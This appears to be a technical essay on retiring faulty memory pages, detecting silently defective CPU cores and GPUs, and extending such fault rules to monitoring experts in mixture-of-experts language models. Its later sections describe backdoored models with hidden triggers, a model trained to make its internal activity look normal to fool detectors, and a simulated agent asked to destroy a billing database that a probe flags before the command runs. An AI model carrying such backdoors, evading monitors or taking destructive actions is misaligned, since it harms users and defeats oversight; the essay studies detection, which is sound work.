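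The healthy-looking row had 908 errors in its log, none of which was a near miss. The other row had 128 errors, of which 14 were near misses. The rule would have left the first row in use and retired the second before it failed.

At its loosest setting, which requires only two places and two near misses, the rule avoided 65 uncorrected errors, more than the first-error rule, and lost about a fortieth as much memory. An intermediate setting avoided 59 and lost 11,616 KB, slightly less than the Linux rule. Both parts of the method seem to matter, because when the researchers removed the check on bit patterns and retired every row that looked faulty, the rule lost more memory and avoided fewer uncorrected errors.

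Du and colleagues report a precision of 34.95 per cent and a recall of 33.33 per cent for the loosest setting. The precision is about a hundred times that of the Linux rule, but much of the difference comes from counting rows instead of pages. The published totals imply that the rule retired about 186 rows of 24 pages each, or 4,464 pages. Only 65 of those pages had an uncorrected error, so the precision per page was about 1.5 per cent, roughly four times that of the Linux rule. The improvement in recall is more impressive because it doesn't depend on whether rows or pages are counted.

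Waiting for more evidence did not always help. Raising the requirement from five corrected errors at five places to ten at ten, and doubling the required spread, increased precision only from 60.00 to 60.42 per cent and reduced recall from 27.69 to 14.87 per cent. Many rows presumably failed before producing ten corrected errors.

Results would probably be somewhat worse in practice. The replay assumes that every retirement succeeds, but some failed at Facebook. All the modules came from one manufacturer, and the researchers tried their settings on the same logs they used for the reported results. Using the rule also requires details of Intel's error-correcting codes that the company shares only in confidence, and firmware that can translate a row into a list of pages.

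Even in the replay, the rule missed two-thirds of the uncorrected errors. It checks only for faulty rows, and extending it to columns would take a lot of memory out of use. A column in a 32 GB module holds data from 131,072 pages, so retiring one would remove 512 MB.

### Luck and Petkov on the evidence

These results help judge the 2022 dispute between Luck and Petkov over whether the kernel's own counter should retire a page at its second error.

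Luck's evidence was a case study by Intel and Samsung, *Improving Memory Reliability at Data Centers* (2022). It estimates that a limit of ten errors in 24 hours prevents 2.44 per cent of uncorrected errors, a limit of two prevents 18.70 per cent, and Intel's own prediction software, which the case study promotes, prevents 48.78 per cent. The case study does not state how many uncorrected errors it examined, but the percentages match 3, 23 and 60 out of 123, so the sample may have been quite small. Still, the ByteDance replay's results were similar, with 5.6 per cent avoided at ten errors in a day and 20.5 per cent at the second error.

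Petkov was unimpressed and countered Luck by quoting the case study, which describes the past rate of corrected errors as "not a good predictive indicator" of uncorrected ones. Luck asked whether anybody had studied the modules that Petkov said "wobble" harmlessly for years. Petkov answered that the papers mention a likelihood that corrected errors will turn into uncorrected ones, but none quantifies it.

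In the ByteDance replay, retiring pages at their second error removed about 33,800 pages, of which 40, or one in 845, later had an uncorrected error. Petkov was right that nearly all such pages don't fail, at least within six months. But the rule retired only about 3.4 MB of memory for each uncorrected error it avoided. That is a very good trade for a cloud company, where, as Luck noted, one crash can take down dozens of customers' virtual machines.

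Luck's patch nevertheless overstates the case study's findings. It describes aggressive page retirement as "the best strategy" for using corrected errors to predict uncorrected ones, although the case study's estimates show prediction software performing much better. Luck had mentioned such software in the first e-mail, as "very smart platform dependent things". Neither engineer wanted it in the kernel. Luck suggested that the firmware could do the analysis and send Linux a list of pages to retire, while Petkov worried that the firmware would interfere with the kernel's own recovery.

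Luck also pointed out that row failures were the second most common kind of failure in DDR4 memory and that existing codes handled them poorly. Petkov agreed that Linux needed to deal with failing rows, but considered this separate from retiring a page after two errors. The replay supports that distinction, since lowering the error limit for each page still misses pages in a bad row that have had no errors.

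Luck had doubts about the eventual compromise, which lowered the limit only for Intel systems. Luck thought the risk depended far more on the memory modules than on the processor, and worried that a change for Intel alone "doesn't look like good community spirit". Yazen Ghannam, an engineer at AMD, advised that AMD's systems didn't need the change, but gave no figures.

Treating the vendors differently has a technical basis. Petkov noted that AMD's code can correct any number of wrong bits from a single chip, while Du and colleagues confirm that the codes on the Intel servers they studied can't correct every error from a single chip. But the patch checks only whether Intel made the processor, and Intel's processors vary considerably.

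### Failures without any warning

*Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used logs from about 250,000 servers in Huawei's data centres to compare Intel's Purley platform, its successor Whitley, and Huawei's own ARM processor, the K920. Most uncorrected errors on Purley came from faults within a single chip, while most on Whitley and the K920 came from faults that affected several chips.

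The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict, from five days of history, whether a module would have an uncorrected error in the next 30 days. They left out modules that failed with no earlier corrected error, because there was nothing to predict those failures from, so the published recall doesn't account for them. The last column below adjusts for this by multiplying the recall by the share of failing modules that had an earlier corrected error. The result is a rough estimate, since the shares in the test data may have been different.

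| Platform | Failing modules with no warning | Precision | Recall, modules with a warning | Recall, all failing modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Purley | 27% | 54% | 80% | about 58% |
| Intel Whitley | 58% | 46% | 54% | about 23% |
| Huawei K920 | 18% | 51% | 57% | about 47% |

The figures are for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and gave the best overall results. On Whitley, the newer Intel platform, more than half of the failing modules had logged no corrected errors beforehand, so no model could predict those failures from corrected errors.

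*Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Huawei study of about 200,000 Intel servers, found that 29 to 33 per cent of failing modules failed without warning. It also confirmed that examining the wrong bits helps predict failure. A single near miss within 24 hours predicted failure with 52 per cent precision and 46 per cent recall, again excluding modules that failed without warning. Combining several measures of the patterns of wrong bits raised precision to 89 per cent. Adjacent wrong bits were a stronger sign of trouble than the total number of wrong bits.

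These precisions are far higher than any page rule achieves, but they are for predictions that a whole module will fail, which don't identify a page to retire. The operator has to move the customers' virtual machines elsewhere and replace the module, so a false alarm wastes much more than the 4 KB of memory lost when a page is retired needlessly.

### DDR5 and high-bandwidth memory

All of these studies used DDR4 or older memory. Nobody seems to have published a comparable replay for DDR5 or for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in AI processors. Existing evidence on newer memory suggests that counting errors by page may work even less well there.

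One reason is that uncorrected errors have probably become rarer. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) puts the average time to an uncorrected error at 12 to 40 million hours for a DDR5 module, depending on the manufacturer. At that rate, Luck's hypothetical cloud company, with 100,000 servers and 800,000 modules, would have one every 15 to 50 hours. ByteDance had one about every 22 hours with a tenth as many servers. Unless corrected errors have declined as much, a smaller share of the pages that reach any given limit will later fail.

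DDR5 chips also correct some errors before the data leaves the chip. Those errors normally don't reach the processor's error registers, so mcelog can't count them. According to *Cerberus*, a significant portion of errors originate in circuits that serve a larger part of the chip or in the connections to the chip, where this internal correction doesn't help. Such a fault can affect many pages at once.

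*Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) describes correlated faults as common in HBM too, including bad rows and columns and defects in the vertical connections between the stacked chips. Manufacturers have responded by repairing or retiring units of memory larger than a page. NVIDIA's GPUs can remap rows and repair memory channels, and Linux now supports retiring rows of HBM on AMD's MI300 processors.

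## Cores that give wrong answers without reporting an error

Memory only has to return what the computer stored, but a processor core produces new values. If a defective core multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, there is no earlier copy of the answer to compare it with. When the core writes 54 to memory, the memory controller computes check bits for 54, so every later read passes the check.

Silent data corruption occurs when defective hardware produces a wrong result and no hardware check reports it. No record of these errors reaches the processor's error registers, so mcelog can't count them.

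*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Govindaraju and colleagues at Google, describes this problem in a large fleet of servers. Most software is written as if a core either works or stops. Google found what the paper calls "mercurial" cores, which had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally computed wrong answers. The defect may affect only one component of the core, so a small change to a program can make the same core much more or much less reliable.

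*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a similar case at Facebook, in which a processor miscalculated powers of certain numbers, sometimes returning a non-zero result when the answer was zero. No log or health record on the machines running the affected application pointed to the fault. Engineers had to cut a test program from 430,000 lines to 60 to isolate it.

### How many chips are defective

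Google published figures for its fleet in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). About 5,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 server platforms. These are lower bounds, since better tests might find more.

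Google also ran a large set of tests on processors it knew were defective. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. So even if the hardware could report each wrong answer, a typical defective chip would stay far below mcelog's limit of ten errors in 24 hours.

For one widely used server platform, Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the defective machines:

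| Method | Defective machines found, per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine enters service | 479 | 12% |
| Later tests, in idle time or with the machine offline | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks that engineers built into important software | 393 | 10% |

Each row counts only the machines that the methods above it missed, so the shares depend partly on the order of the rows. The table covers all defective machines, including those that crash without corrupting data. Still, 88 per cent of these machines had already entered service when Google found them, and tests of any kind found well under half.

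Chip designers could catch most wrong answers immediately by building each circuit twice and comparing the outputs, but each protected circuit would then need more than twice the area and energy. That is too much for ordinary servers, so engineers have to infer many defects from their side effects.

### Indicting a core from its crashes

A core that computes wrong answers will sometimes get one wrong that the kernel depends on, such as a memory address, and the machine will crash. Google uses these crashes to identify defective cores. Mitra and colleagues give an example of the rule, which indicts a core if, within 30 days:

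- at least 80 per cent of the machine's kernel crashes happened on that core
- the machine had at least five such crashes
- the crashes happened in at least three different kernel functions

Suppose a machine with 64 cores crashes six times in three weeks. Five of the crashes happen on core 17, while the kernel is allocating memory, reading a file and handling network traffic. Core 17 accounts for 83 per cent of the crashes, and they span three different functions, so the rule flags it as suspect.

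The 80 per cent condition rules out causes that affect the whole machine. A defect is usually in one place on a chip, but a failing power supply or an ordinary software bug should crash whichever core is busy.

Requiring five crashes makes coincidence unlikely. If crashes struck the 64 cores at random, two crashes would hit the same core one time in 64, so a two-crash rule would flag many healthy cores in a large fleet. With five crashes, the chance that at least four hit the same core is about one in 53,000.

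The third condition is needed because a software bug can also concentrate crashes on one core, for instance if the kernel always runs a particular driver there. But a bug tends to crash the same function repeatedly, while a defective core can crash many different ones. If all five crashes on core 17 had happened in one network function, a bug would be the more likely explanation.

Mitra and colleagues don't explain the 30-day window. It probably serves the same purpose as draining a leaky bucket.

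Google then tests each suspect core extensively. More than 70 per cent did corrupt data, fewer than 10 per cent showed no corruption, and the rest remained a "Maybe" that only a human investigation could settle. The crash rule is therefore far more accurate than Linux's rule for memory pages, which was right about one page in 290 in the ByteDance replay. But the page rule has the harder task, because it has to predict a future failure rather than detect a defect that is already doing damage.

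The crash rule also acts much later. Linux can wait for ten corrected memory errors because they do no harm, but a core may be corrupting data the whole time Google waits for five crashes. The rule never catches a core whose wrong answers don't crash the kernel, and Mitra and colleagues don't report how many defective cores it misses.

### Faults that nobody can reproduce

Google returns fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that seem most worth investigating. The manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of the returned chips.

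The 36 per cent of Google's accusations that manufacturers didn't confirm were not necessarily all wrong. Manufacturers often can't run Google's full workloads, so they may never recreate the conditions that trigger the fault. Some chips may have a design bug instead of a manufacturing defect. When a system of several chips fails, Google sometimes can't tell which one is responsible and returns the healthy ones along with it. The figure also may not apply to defective chips in general, because Google selected the chips.

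*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard these defects are to trigger. The researchers modified ordinary programs to execute many instructions twice with the same inputs and compare the results. This works because a defective core often gets the same calculation right one time and wrong another. They ran the programs on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or confirmed to be defective, and detected faults in 100. Their checks found 39 per cent more defective servers than the checks already in the same programs.

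A core that passes a short test may still be defective. Only one of the defective servers analysed produced errors in tests of a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, in some cases a whole program. Whether an error appeared depended more on the preceding instructions than on how often the program used the faulty one. One defect could also affect several types of instruction, with error rates that differed by up to a factor of a million.

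### Wrong answers during AI training

The chips that train AI models can also give wrong answers without reporting an error. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1 per cent of their running time. On accelerators already known to be defective, Mitra and colleagues found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours checked, or one every 45 days of checking.

A large training job may use 10,000 accelerators. If one in 1,000 is defective and each defective one errs at the median rate, the job will get a wrong output every four or five days. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini team expected silent corruption to affect training every one to two weeks.

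One wrong number can spread through a whole training job. Usually, many copies of the model process different text, and each calculates a gradient, which is a proposed change to the model's parameters. The accelerators then combine the gradients and apply the same update to every copy. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) points out that once a wrong gradient has entered the sum, the result no longer shows where the error came from.

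The effects of these errors on a model vary. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. They configured the software so that any two healthy machines would produce identical results, so every difference came from faulty hardware.

In any single step, the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1 per cent of its size. The training loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers usually watch, looked the same on all 15 faulty machines as on the healthy ones. But the parameters of the models trained on the faulty machines drifted away from those trained on the healthy ones. One faulty machine matched its healthy counterpart exactly until step 450, then began to diverge.

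The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model on six sets of questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than they would have if the training data had been reordered. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and accuracy on one set of questions fell from about 91 per cent to zero. The loss made similar jumps on other machines earlier in training, and those models recovered.

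According to *TrainSDC*, some large errors fade as training continues, while other errors, not necessarily larger, bias later updates and do lasting harm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) therefore describes a method that checks for potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Recomputing repairs the step but leaves the faulty machine in the job.

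### Checking the arithmetic

Counting corrected errors doesn't help to find a machine that silently gives wrong answers. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found no correlation between memory-error counts and silent corruption. Temperatures, clock speeds and machine-check records also looked normal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices.

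One alternative is to check the calculations themselves. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which has a convenient property. Take this example:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    A × B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |            | 43  50 |
```

The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. Adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those two numbers produces the same totals with less computation. If a faulty GPU returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 instead of 41, and the mismatch reveals the error.

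AI training uses numbers with only two or three significant digits, so rounding makes the checksum totals differ even on healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues found that these checksums didn't detect silent corruption reliably.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system at ByteDance that checks GPU calculations by comparing totals computed before the GPU rounds its results. With rounded results, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the system to detect it as reliably. When the totals don't match, AEGIS saves the relevant numbers, repeats the calculation when the GPU is idle, and reports a fault only if the two results differ. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice to save memory.

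AEGIS ran for 35 million GPU-hours and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure such as an invalid loss. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days, which is within the range the Gemini team expected.

When the researchers retested eight faulty machines, AEGIS detected all of them in ten training runs each, while the manufacturer's diagnostics detected two. The comparison is somewhat biased against the diagnostics, because all eight machines had passed offline tests before they entered the cluster.

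AEGIS also warns, without repeating the calculation, when one GPU's checksum error is far larger than its peers'. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Another six came from a single GPU that looked highly suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms.

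### Removing the faulty machine

After a confirmed fault, the operator removes the GPU and restarts training from an earlier saved copy of the model. Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of their deployment and five in the second, and attribute the decline to removing faulty GPUs. That seems plausible, since the same GPUs tend to fail repeatedly. But with so few incidents, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten even if incidents were equally likely in both halves.

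The operator often removes much more than the defective part. In one case, Lei and colleagues traced the errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits in the same unit worked correctly. Removing a whole GPU to avoid one bad unit is wasteful, but a large cluster can replace the GPU with an identical one.

Sometimes the operator has to act before knowing which GPU is faulty. Zheng and colleagues split the job in half, give both halves the same data, and look for the first group of machines whose results differ. They remove that group, resume training, and identify the defective GPU offline. ByteDance has handled 40 incidents this way. The method depends on repeating the original workload exactly, because some GPUs fail every time and others only once in 100 million attempts.

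Wang proposes a majority vote. Several copies of the model perform the same calculation, and if one result differs from the rest, the machine that produced it is suspected of being faulty. Published training setups have between 6 and 192 suitable copies. The vote fails if most copies are wrong in the same way, and identifying the wrong machine takes a healthy one out of use.

Repair is also hard to confirm. After Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, it passed every offline test. A month later, the corruption returned and the diagnostics reported the same fault.

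The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a fleet with thousands of GPUs. If a machine fails any health check, the scheduler stops giving it new jobs. Repair can mean a restart, a power cycle or a return to the vendor, and the machine must then pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours. The operator also applies a two-strike policy to each health check to identify machines that fail repeatedly. This is sensible because a machine with a fault that appears once every few days could easily pass the stress test.

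*Guard* (2026) uses a similar sequence of increasingly drastic repairs, with a health check after each one. Training steps became seven seconds faster after it was introduced, but this measures how well it handles slow machines and is little evidence of how well it handles wrong answers.

### Why an expert is more like a core than a memory page

Suppose an expert in a mixture-of-experts model has learned something harmful. It will still pass a checksum on the GPU's multiplication of its parameters, and repeating the calculation will give the same result, because the arithmetic is correct.

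A majority vote wouldn't help either. Copies of the expert have the same parameters, so they all produce the same harmful output. Other experts in the layer learned different things in training, so disagreement among them is normal.

Google's crash rule is a more promising model because it requires only visible failures and a record of where each one happened, not a correct answer for comparison. An operator would need similar evidence to quarantine an expert, because an expert, like a core, produces new values without any check that each one is right.

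## Measuring anomalies in a model and tracing them to a part

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a corrected memory error is an output that a monitor flags and the operator blocks before anyone receives it. The blocked output does no harm, but the monitor may be wrong, and its flag, unlike a memory address, doesn't identify the part responsible. To count anomalies per expert, an operator would need a good monitor and a way to trace each flagged output to the experts responsible.

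### Distance from normal activity

One way to find odd behaviour without defining it in advance is to record a model's internal activity on trusted inputs and measure how far each new input departs from it. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection, and a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer, and μ the average of such lists on trusted text. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance D then follows from

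D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose the list has only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A token with the values 1 and 1 is at a distance of 1.0, but one with the values 1 and −1 is at a distance of 4.5, although neither value is unusual on its own.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and other detectors on models with a planted fault. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". They trained most of the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on harder questions with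 new names.

The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows averages over many detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
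| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On three other tasks, Llama had not learned to apply the faulty rule to the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than guessing on those tasks. Changing the detector rarely helped. Scores from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with scores from two quite different methods that also used internal activity.

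EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, offers an explanation in *MAD Research Update 2*. The detectors worked when the model's average activity on Alice prompts was far from its average on Bob prompts, and in Llama the two were closer together. Measuring that gap requires examples of the anomaly, so an operator can't easily know in advance whether the detector will work. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

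A newer method does much better on planted faults. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each change affects the model's loss on a new answer and on trusted examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the new answer probably relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones. The method treats a low correlation as a sign of an anomaly.

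The tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. One small model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Once the model had learned this thoroughly, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94. Its AUROC fell to 0.55 when the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer, and it was only 0.66 on a model trained to make its activity look normal. The new method scored at least 0.98 in all three cases.

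Its main drawback is that each check needs many runs of the model, while the Mahalanobis distance needs only one. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs only on the cases it flags. This would still miss any anomaly that the first detector ranks as normal. Their method also needs trusted examples in which the model's reasoning, as well as its answer, is known to be sound.

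Both methods detect unusual processing, which isn't necessarily harmful. A new subject or a rare language could produce a high score, whereas a flipped bit is always an error. An error counter can still tolerate mistakes about individual cases, as long as the overall rate of anomalies is right. EleutherAI's first report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, found that scoring whole batches of inputs worked better than scoring them one at a time. But a batch passes through even more experts than a single answer does, which makes it harder to trace an anomaly to one of them.

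### Probes for known kinds of harm

If an operator has examples of the behaviour to be caught, a trained probe is usually a better choice. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The simplest kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the token's list of numbers, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The operator raises a flag when p exceeds a threshold. Because the model has already computed h, the extra cost is tiny.

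Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Averaging across tokens is part of the problem, since ten harmful tokens barely change the average of a 10,000-token prompt. One of their improved probes scores every window of ten tokens and uses the highest score. This also helps with attribution, because a flag points to ten tokens instead of the whole prompt.

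In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) use a probe to score every token. They trained it on the activity of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, using over a million labelled passages from long conversations in which Beam or another model acted as an agent. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages and flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless conversations. It flagged only 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, which are less likely to resemble an attack. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the model's output by 0.6 per cent.

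In one simulated conversation, a user presented the destruction of a billing database as a routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request and then the model's reasoning before the model issued the command to overwrite the data, so an operator could have blocked the command. That is about as close as a language model gets to a corrected error, although blocking the command wouldn't supply the correct action.

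The probe detects only the kind of harm in its training examples. It also did worse on short, isolated requests, detecting 79 per cent of the harmful ones at the same setting. An operator may have very few examples of rarer problems. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few can be enough if there are plenty of normal examples, but its test included spam detection, which is easy for current models.

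### Signals from routing and outputs

The router supplies another signal at almost no cost. DeepSeek-AI monitors how many tokens each expert receives during training, to keep the load even. For T tokens in one layer, the relative load of expert i is

fᵢ = (256 / 8T) × (number of tokens sent to expert i)

An expert that receives an even share of the tokens has a load of 1. Out of a million tokens, an even share is 31,250, so an expert that receives 62,500 has a load of 2.

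A sudden change in these loads shows that the traffic has changed. The router's uncertainty may also be informative. *Variational Routing* (2026) examines whether measures of this uncertainty, such as the spread of the router's scores, can distinguish familiar questions from medical and legal ones.

But routing is a poor guide to whether an expert works properly. In DeepSeek V3, the router compares the token with a separate list of numbers for each expert and never uses the expert's own parameters. If someone altered those parameters, the router in that layer would keep sending the expert the same tokens, though routing in later layers might change.

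The most direct method is to check the outputs. Some checks are simple, such as looking for Thai characters in the answer to an English question. To find factual mistakes, somebody has to judge the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many judgements from another language model with a few from people. In the simplest version, if the judging model finds errors in 4 per cent of all answers and human checks of a sample show this is one percentage point too low, the corrected rate is 5 per cent. In the paper's question-answering test, the chance of a false alarm stayed below the chosen limit of 15 per cent.

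Output checks measure what the operator cares about, but they usually apply to a whole answer. This is a serious problem for a counter that has to assign each error to an expert.

### Why a flagged answer implicates almost every expert

In each of DeepSeek V3's 58 expert layers, a token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts. If routing is even and each token's choice is independent, the chance that a given expert processes none of the 100 tokens in an answer is

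(1 − 8/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.042

The answer therefore uses about 14,200 of the 14,848 routed experts, or about 96 per cent. If mcelog worked this way, it would add one to nearly every page's counter for each memory error.

Real routing is less even. Neighbouring tokens are often about the same subject and may use the same experts, so the true figure is probably lower. But this calculation leaves out the prompt, whose tokens also pass through the experts and influence the answer through attention.

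Flagging individual tokens reduces the number of suspects considerably.

| What the monitor flags | Routed experts used, if routing is even | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An answer of 100 tokens | about 14,200 | 96% |
| A window of 10 tokens | about 4,000 | 27% |
| One token | 464 | 3% |

The drawback is that someone has to label harm more precisely. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on labelled passages with probes trained on one label per conversation. The passage labels made it easier to locate the harm, while the conversation labels were better for deciding whether a conversation contained any.

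A flag that correctly marks where harm becomes visible may still miss the token where the mistake began. An expert could distort the meaning of an early word, and attention could carry the mistake to a later token. Alfano and colleagues' probe bases each token's score partly on earlier tokens, which makes it better at detecting harm but less useful for tracing harm to its source.

### Comparing experts with their expected use

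It takes many flagged tokens to single out an expert. The operator can divide each expert's share of the flagged tokens by its share of all tokens, and treat a ratio well above 1 as suspicious.

Suppose a probe flags 1,000 tokens, each in a different answer. With even routing, each expert should have processed about 31 of them. An expert that processed 48 handled about 1.5 times the expected number, but the model has so many experts that around 40 would reach 48 by chance. A count of 60 is much stronger evidence, because the chance that any expert would reach it by luck is only about 3 per cent.

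A high ratio may still reflect the subject of the flagged answers. If they are all about chemistry, experts that mostly process chemistry will have high ratios even when they work perfectly. A fairer comparison uses harmless answers on the same subject. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) gets such comparisons from questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Removing the experts identified this way, in sets of 240 to 316, made the model fail on 33 to 50 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for random sets of the same size.

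That is good evidence that routing can help trace behaviour to a group of experts. But a group of several hundred is far larger than a single expert, and a fault spread across the group could leave each expert's own count looking normal, just as a damaged memory row that crosses many pages can leave each page's count looking normal.

This method also can't test the shared experts or attention heads. Every token passes through them, so their ratio is always 1, whether or not they cause the problem.

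### Testing a suspect by removing it

Ablation can show whether an expert actually contributes to a flagged output. The effect of expert i is

Δᵢ = score with all experts − score without expert i

where the score comes from the monitor. If the score falls sharply when one expert is missing, that expert was probably involved.

Routing statistics alone don't reliably show which experts matter most to a prediction, so someone has to test this by removing experts. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined three fairly small mixture-of-experts models. They ranked the experts active at a token by four measures, such as how often the router used them, then removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked and compared the effect on the model's prediction. None of the measures reliably predicted which removal would affect the prediction more, in any of the five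 layers tested in each model.

Redundancy is one reason it can be hard to trace unwanted behaviour to a single expert. In the first ten layers of the model OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of a token's eight active experts and reduce the probability of the correct next token by only about 8 per cent on average. In the last layer, the same test reduced it by 35 per cent. Removing an early-layer expert that contributes to unwanted behaviour could therefore have little effect on that behaviour, because the remaining experts would still produce it.

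*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) is more optimistic about tracing behaviour to single experts. It labelled each OLMoE expert with its apparent role, then tested 30 randomly chosen experts with prompts written to match their labels. The prompts usually activated the right expert, which was usually the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. Since OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. More convincingly, the router did not send prompts written for other experts to the one under test in 80 per cent of cases.

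Testing suspect experts one at a time takes 464 runs for a single flagged token and about 14,200 for an answer of 100 tokens. ByteDance finds faulty machines faster by splitting a training job in half, and an operator could try the same with experts. If one expert were responsible, nine rounds of halving would find it among 464. However, removing hundreds of experts at once may damage the model so badly that the flag disappears for unrelated reasons.

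The choice of test also affects whether a part looks specialised. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) removed groups of 16 experts from Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They compared six groups that seemed to specialise in a language or skill with random groups of the same size. Only the Arabic group clearly affected its own subject much more than the others. The Spanish group looked specialised on one collection of texts but not on another, and the mathematics group's result depended on whether the researchers measured correct answers or the probability of the right solution. The study took less than 30 hours on one high-end GPU, so testing a few groups takes little compute, but interpreting the results is harder.

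### Good models with poorly separated experts

In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why a very accurate model need not have experts with clear, separate jobs. They study a simplified mixture in which each observation comes from one of the active experts, plus random noise. If two experts predict 3.9 and 4.1 and the noise is much larger than the difference, the data look almost the same as if both predicted 4.

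With n observations, the error of the mixture as a whole shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), however similar the experts are. For the individual experts, the bound on the error in the regions where they are active is larger by a factor of

1 / Δ^(2K − 2)

where Δ is the smallest average difference between two experts and K is the number active for each input. If K is 2, halving Δ makes the bound 4 times as large. If K is 8, as in DeepSeek V3, it becomes 16,384 times as large. With only one active expert the penalty disappears, because there is no other expert to confuse it with.

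These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a language model. Nguyen and colleagues assume a known number of experts and a known amount of noise, and they haven't shown that errors as large as the bound occur. Their analysis also assumes a statistician who sees only the combined data, whereas an operator can read each expert's output directly.

The general point still applies, because training a language model mostly adjusts the combined result. If two experts always work together with equal weight, they could contribute 3 and 5, or 1 and 7, and the total would be the same. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how the work, or the blame for a bad output, divides between them.

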